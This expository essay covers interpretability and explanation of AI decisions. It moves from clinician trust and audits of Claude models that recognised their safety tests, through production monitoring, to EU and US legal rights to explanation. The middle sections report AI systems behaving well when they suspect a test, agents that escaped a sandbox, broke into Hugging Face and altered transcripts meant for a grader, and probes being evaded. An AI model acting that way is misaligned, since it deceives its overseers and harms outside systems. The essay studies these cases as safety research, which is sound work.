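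Every alert in the study was correct, so Rahman and colleagues could not observe how clinicians respond to conflicting explanations of a false alarm, when the conflict might be a useful warning. An explanation can also match the vital sign that set off the alarm without being faithful to the model. If a model predicted a fall in blood pressure from a rising heart rate, the faithful explanation would name the heart rate, but clinicians could easily prefer one that named blood pressure. Twelve clinicians said they trusted explanations more when they agreed with their own thinking, and one senior doctor preferred the second method because "it fits with my ground truth".

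Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less as clinicians gain experience with it. That is plausible, but they interviewed each person about a desktop prototype and did not follow anyone over time. Eleven participants had used decision tools without AI, and the other three worked with paper charts, so the participants were mostly predicting how they would behave. Ten wanted a tool to show useful data such as trends in vital signs, seven wanted short explanations they could open if needed, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased.

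### A language model that recognised its tests

Developers of large language models have begun to use interpretability to check their own safety tests. The best-known case is Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The company gave the model scenarios that might lead it to misbehave, including emails it could use for blackmail. James Henry, a blogger who builds probes of language models, reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the model took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios but said in more than 80 per cent of them that it suspected a test (Henry, 2026).

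If the scenarios were independent and the model behaved the same way in real use, a clean result in all 100 would be strong evidence. The highest rate of misalignment $p$ that would still produce such a result one time in twenty is given by

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.03$$

so a rate above about 3 per cent would be unlikely. But fewer than 20 of the clean results came from scenarios in which the model had not voiced suspicion. Replacing 100 by 20 raises the limit to about 14 per cent. And the model may have recognised some of those tests without mentioning it.

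The researchers therefore looked at its activations. They found that internal signs of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training, and that these signs were active when the model read the blackmail emails, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. To find out whether recognising a test affected the model's behaviour, they used steering. One simple version starts from two sentences, "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The difference between the activations that they produce gives a direction $d$. While the model works through a test, a program changes each activation $h$ to

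$$h' = h - \alpha d$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push towards "real".

The steered model mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it began to misbehave. Henry reports that most settings produced misaligned actions in 0 to 5 per cent of cases, and the worst in 8 to 9 per cent. Random directions had neither effect, so general disruption of the model is an unlikely cause. Even the worst rate was no higher than the predecessor model's, which was about 11 per cent.

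Researchers interpret this differently. Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report on the model's tests published at its release, more cautiously notes that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. On either interpretation, the model may behave somewhat worse outside tests. If it only needs reminding, developers could plausibly remind it in other ways, but a model that sets out to pass tests would be much harder to trust.

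The steering may also have suppressed more than the model's recognition of the test. A direction that represents "AI safety" could also influence how the model behaves in real situations, and steering against it might make the model less careful. Comparing the direction with random ones does not rule this out. The DeepMind team calls such side effects a core difficulty of the method.

The study cast more doubt on the score of zero than on the model. In all of Anthropic's attempts to suppress recognition of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least comparably to earlier models and usually better. The named features explained only a small part of the variation in its behaviour. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to test awareness. Anthropic concluded that developers need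 more realistic tests, because even a perfect understanding of a contrived test would not be enough to predict behaviour in real use. It also recommended examining a model's internals as a standard part of safety testing before release.

The DeepMind team says in its summary that the ability to evaluate the model "broke" and that interpretability researchers fixed it. Elsewhere in the same post, the team says more accurately that steering partially mitigated the problem. The rate ranges from 0 to 9 per cent depending on the direction and strength of the steering, so a customer cannot use it to determine how often the model will misbehave.

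### What interpretability added to later audits

Anthropic continued to use these methods with Claude Opus 4.5, to investigate cases in which the model had left out concerning information about the company and to try again to suppress its recognition of tests. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026, its researchers could read plain-English descriptions of the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these descriptions helped to diagnose unsafe behaviour and revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They checked these findings with other methods, such as varying the prompts, which matters because the descriptions contain many false statements.

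Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. The company has so far found only modest effects on behaviour but considers the trend worth watching. A developer who read only the model's text would not know how often it had recognised a test without saying so.

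Interpretability has therefore mainly helped Anthropic to judge its tests and to investigate behaviour it had already noticed. This evidence comes from Anthropic's accounts of auditing its own models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present theirs as case studies. The accounts show that the company uses the tools in its decisions about new models, but not what share of faults the tools would find. Outsiders also cannot tell how the models would have behaved after release if Anthropic had relied on ordinary tests alone.

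### Changes of direction at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The Claude Sonnet 4.5 study also influenced what other researchers worked on. Google DeepMind's team used it as the motivating example when it announced in December 2025 that it was turning away from reverse-engineering. The researchers who steered the model only partly understood how it worked. Their best tool was a direction from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, although the field had put a great deal of effort into them.

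DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activations while using few parts at a time, but did not know how much a smaller error would improve its understanding of the model. Practical tasks were more informative. For example, classifiers built from a few named parts mostly failed to cope better with unfamiliar data. The team now gives sparse autoencoders lower priority, although it still considers them useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

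Under the new approach, which the team calls pragmatic interpretability, researchers choose a task with a measurable result, such as predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They try simple methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the chain of thought, and develop more complex ones only if those fail. The team acknowledges that such tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that responds only to open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically.

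Anthropic's change came a year later and had somewhat different causes. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems, at Anthropic and elsewhere. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers need to know why. Interpretability researchers are naturally interested in what a model was representing when it acted, and Lindsey's team has spent much of its recent effort investigating this.

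Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic has ruled out full reverse-engineering. DeepMind's researchers call it one bet among several, and Anthropic's still do basic research. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. He argues that researchers can now understand most individual units in models with up to trillions of parameters, and he wants AI agents to run experiments on them. Henry notes that these numbers come from preliminary audits and that the example from the largest model is a hand-picked part of it. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. This shows commercial interest in the idea but isn't evidence that it is right.

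### Monitoring models in use

Audits before release cover only the situations that testers think of, so developers also monitor models while customers use them. Lindsey reports that tools for putting activations into words have improved enough that Anthropic now runs monitors based on them in production. The team does not yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main defence.

An unreliable monitor can still be useful alongside another one. Suppose that a program reading the chain of thought misses a share $m_1$ of dangerous actions and a monitor of activations misses a share $m_2$. If their failures are independent, the share that both miss is

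$$m_1 \times m_2$$

With $m_1 = 0.2$ and $m_2 = 0.6$, the combined share is 12 per cent, so even a poor second monitor removes two fifths of the remaining misses. If the second monitor fails on every case that the first one misses, the share stays at 20 per cent. Neel Nanda, of DeepMind's team, makes this case for interpretability in a passage that Henry quotes. He calls it "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy" that adds value if it has some signal and fails in different cases from the other layers.

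There is some reason to expect this, because a model can leave something out of its text while still representing it internally. But a model may also learn to evade the second monitor. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues that cut a probe's detection rate to zero, though this required access to the probe or control over the model's training. He also says he has not yet shown that his own probes work on agents that know about them.

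False alarms are a bigger problem in production than in an auditing game, where every model has a hidden problem to find. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 of a million conversations are dangerous, and a monitor catches 8 of them but also flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. Reviewers would receive about 1,000 false alarms along with 8 correct alerts. A tool that helps a researcher study one model may therefore not be accurate enough to stop conversations automatically.

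A monitor also has to be running to be useful. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By its own estimate, OpenAI's existing monitor, which reads chains of thought rather than activations, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

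Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify the transcripts because they believed a grader would read them. METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7 per cent of those it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. Henry searched the 91 pages of METR's report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

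Henry argues that the incident supports reading models' internals, since an agent can't edit its activations as easily as a transcript. It is a good reason to preserve a model after an incident so that investigators can run it again and examine its internals. No one knows whether the activations would have revealed the plan in time. Henry quotes the DeepMind team's view that most existing interpretability methods struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought, all of which are typical of such incidents.

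The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood. A developer could test its monitor by adding known examples of dangerous behaviour to ordinary traffic without telling the reviewers, then publishing how many they caught and how many harmless conversations they stopped. This would be more informative than a list of companies that use monitors or a year without reported incidents, because a company with no reported incidents may have an effective monitor, a well-behaved model or a monitor that misses things.

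## What the law requires to be explained

Companies mostly use explanations of their models internally, but the law sometimes requires them to give one to the person affected. This duty comes from data protection law and, more recently, the AI Act in the European Union, and from decades-old credit law in the United States. The laws differ in what they require companies to explain, and existing methods can meet some of these requirements more easily than others.

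### A refused phone contract in Vienna

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy. The dispute led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain.

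The legal case for requiring explanations depends on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask what an organisation does with their data. For automated decisions, this includes "meaningful information about the logic involved".

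CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her this information. The company went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that this explanation did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score.

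A little arithmetic shows why. If a score gives equal weight to $n$ factors, and $v_j$ is the value that the company assigns to a person on factor $j$, then

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j$$

Suppose a customer's score is the average of three factors, such as age, address and sex, each with a value from 0 to 100. One customer has values of 90, 80 and 70 and scores 80, while another has values of 20, 30 and 10 and scores 20. The statement that the factors are weighted equally is true for both customers, but it leaves out their values, the rule that turns an address into a value, and the score a customer needs to pass.

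The 2019 decision was final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, rejected CK's application. The city held that the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new. She sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose. The expert listed the data about her it had processed, the formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

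The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK received, including a score, showed that she had very good credit, yet the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

### What the court said an explanation must convey

The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", whose sense varies between the GDPR's language versions. In some versions it mainly means that the information must be useful or relevant, and in others that it must be important. The English and German words can also mean that it must be easy to understand. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the right's purpose and reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, so the GDPR gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result.

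The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Interpretability researchers call this faithfulness. A plausible explanation from a second model that imitates the first would not meet this requirement if the two models relied on different data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

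However, neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Gilpin's team made a similar point about neural networks, for which a list of every parameter and operation is a complete explanation but not a useful one. The drawback of the ruling is that a shorter, simpler explanation contains less to check. CK could not have done much with a formula, but an expert working for her could have. The judgment does not prevent a company from supplying both a formula and a simple explanation, or the Vienna court from requiring more than a summary.

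The court also suggested that, for a credit profile, a national court could find it transparent enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company can produce this explanation for any model, including a deep network, by changing the data and running the model again. This requires no attribution method, so it avoids the problem that two such methods may give conflicting reasons for the same refusal.

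Such statements can still mislead. Suppose CK was refused because of both her address and her age, and no single change would have reversed the decision. A company that varied one input at a time could truthfully report that neither a different address nor a different age would have changed the result, even though the two together decided her case. With dozens of inputs, many combinations of changes would reverse a refusal, and the company chooses which to mention. An explanation meant to help people get credit next time should mention things they can change, but one meant to help them contest a decision should also mention things they can't, such as the fact that a customer would have passed if she were a man.

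The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It pointed out that a different part of Article 15 lets people check whether the data held about them are correct. But if the Vienna court confirms that the real assessment differed from the one CK was shown, the company has to explain the difference. This may be the most useful part of the ruling for her, because it stops the company from explaining a calculation it didn't act on.

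### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was secrecy. Austria's data protection act supported it by generally excluding access when it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a provision, because the conflict between access and secrecy has to be weighed case by case and a member state can't settle it in advance.

A company that believes the requested information contains trade secrets, or protected data about other people, must hand it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person who requested it may see. Protecting secrets may limit the answer, but it should not result in a refusal to give the person any information.

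*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, calls this a first step. Credit agencies have long refused to disclose how much weight they give to different data, and consumers still can't demand those weights directly but depend on an official to decide.

This arrangement helps with verification because an authority that holds the formula, the values and other people's scores can check whether the company's explanation matches its calculation, which CK can't do with a summary. The authority also needs the skill to do this, and the Vienna court had to appoint an expert for what seems to have been a simple scoring rule. Checking a network with millions of weights would require someone who could run it on altered applications, and a printed copy of the model would be of little use to them.

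### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a second right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives this right to anyone affected by a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, if they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

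The person asks the organisation that used the system, such as a bank, rather than the company that built it. This organisation, called the deployer, must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader than the GDPR's in one respect. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 also covers a loan officer who reads a model's score and then decides. "The role of the AI system" in such a decision is hard to state accurately. The officer may believe the score was one factor among several, but experiments on reliance have found that people can follow a model on most of the cases it gets wrong. A bank could measure the score's influence by having officers judge some applications before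 and after seeing it.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide a right to an explanation. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, concludes in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. CK would therefore still rely on the GDPR. BEUC argues that the court's reading of "meaningful" should also guide Article 86, since both texts use the word and both rights exist to help people exercise their other rights.

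It is not entirely clear whether anyone can invoke Article 86 in December 2026. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and a consumer manual from the Austrian social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave that date for Article 86. The EU amended the timetable in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the general date did not change, but the requirements for Annex III systems were postponed to 2 December 2027.

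The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since August. Two other provisions make this doubtful. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the first of the postponed sections. The amended Article 111 also says that the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the design changes significantly on or after that date. Taken literally, this exempts every Annex III system now in use.

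The second argument seems stronger because it covers the whole Act, not just the postponed sections. A rejected applicant can cite Article 86 today, but the bank has a reasonable counterargument, so the GDPR is the safer basis for a request. Even after 2027, a lender that keeps an old scoring system without significant changes could remain exempt from Article 86 indefinitely, although public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

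The delay also applies to the duty of companies that build high-risk systems to give deployers usable information about them. Until that duty takes effect, a bank that buys a model may be required to give an explanation that only its supplier could provide.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit to a consumer must state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or the lender's internal standards. These rules apply whether a person or a model made the decision.

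The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant had moved too recently. On this point American law requires less than the European court, which wanted people to understand how a company had used their data.

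With a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up, finding the reasons is easy. One method that the commentary accepts compares the applicant's points $s_j$ on each factor with the average $\bar{s}_j$ among applicants who just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls:

$$\text{shortfall}_j = \bar{s}_j - s_j$$

Suppose an applicant has 40 points for payment history, 50 for debt and 20 for the age of her accounts, while applicants who just passed averaged 70, 55 and 45. Her shortfalls are 30, 5 and 25, so the notice would list payment history first and the age of her accounts second. Under the commentary, the lender could also compare her with all applicants. If their averages were 60, 55 and 50, the order of those two reasons would be reversed. Both lists would be lawful, but neither would include the number of points she needed.

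A complex model does not assign separate points to each factor, so a lender has to construct them. Shapley values are an obvious substitute, because they also divide a score among the factors and compare it with that of a chosen group. But some versions give credit to a factor that the model does not use. A notice based on such a version could list a reason that played no part in the refusal, which would violate the accuracy requirement. A lender can reduce this risk by using a readable model, as FICO does, or by changing the factor and running the model again.

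In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons. In a 2023 circular, it added that a lender can't tick the nearest item on the regulation's sample form if the real reason is something else, such as particular purchases. Both circulars interpret the Act and the regulation, which already required specific and accurate reasons.

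### Whether an explanation helps people contest a decision

In 2016, the year the EU adopted the GDPR, Lipton wrote that it was an open question how anyone could prove such an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing". He set two conditions for a useful explanation: its claims could turn out to be false, and people could contest them and get the decision changed if they were. The answers that CK received, or might have received, differ greatly in how well they meet the first condition and in whether they give her something to contest.

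| Answer | Could she show that it was false? | Would it give her something to contest? |
|---|---|---|
| The data had equal weighting | Hardly, without the values | No |
| The formula alone | Only with her values and an expert | No |
| The expert's full list | Yes, with help | Yes, her value on each factor |
| What change would have reversed the result | Yes, if somebody reran the model | Yes, the data that made the difference |
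| The main factors, as in an American notice | Only partly | Partly, if a record is wrong |

The two best answers each make a definite prediction about what the model does, which somebody with access to the model can test. The CJEU requires the explanation to be true, but gives CK no general right to what she would need to prove it false. If she doubts it, she has to persuade an authority or a court to investigate.

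Lipton's second condition is harder to meet. Article 22 lets a person contest a decision and have a human review it, but it doesn't guarantee that the decision will change if a reason proves false. The reviewer may simply confirm it. In CK's case, the European judgment came more than five years after the federal court's decision and still did not settle her dispute. The Court of Justice only interprets the law and leaves the dispute to the national court, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An American notice gives no right of review, although a separate law lets people dispute errors in their credit reports.

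Supporters of a right to explanation accept that it can fail in practice. BEUC warns that without official guidelines Article 86 "risks becoming a purely formal obligation". BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, to justify any refusal within a short deadline, and to give enough detail for a person to complain to a regulator. Its paper quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that other rights determine what an explanation should contain. For example, someone with a right to correct their data needs to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors the company used.

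The first half of that argument is convincing. If a notice cites a missed payment that never happened, the applicant can dispute an error she would otherwise have had no reason to look for. Even a short, incomplete explanation can make this possible if it names the right item.

Discrimination is harder to detect from an explanation. BEUC hopes explanations could reveal that a system used biased data or that nobody had properly validated it, but an explanation of one decision is unlikely to show either. Researchers have found a language model that approved loans more often for members of minority religions, while its explanations cited the applicants' finances. A rejected applicant could have received a specific, intelligible reason with correct figures and never suspected that religion mattered. Finding out requires testing the model's decisions directly, which a regulator can order but a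 single customer usually can't.

Companies also have some incentive to write explanations that discourage further questions. In one experiment on loan recommendations, people shown a more complicated display of a biased model noticed less bias and trusted the model more. A reader may therefore be satisfied with a letter because the decision was good or because the letter was well designed. Similarly, complaints might fall because decisions have improved or because explanations are persuasive. To distinguish between the two, a regulator could rerun the model on a random sample of refusals to check the stated reasons, then publish how many refusals had false reasons and how many of those the lender reversed.
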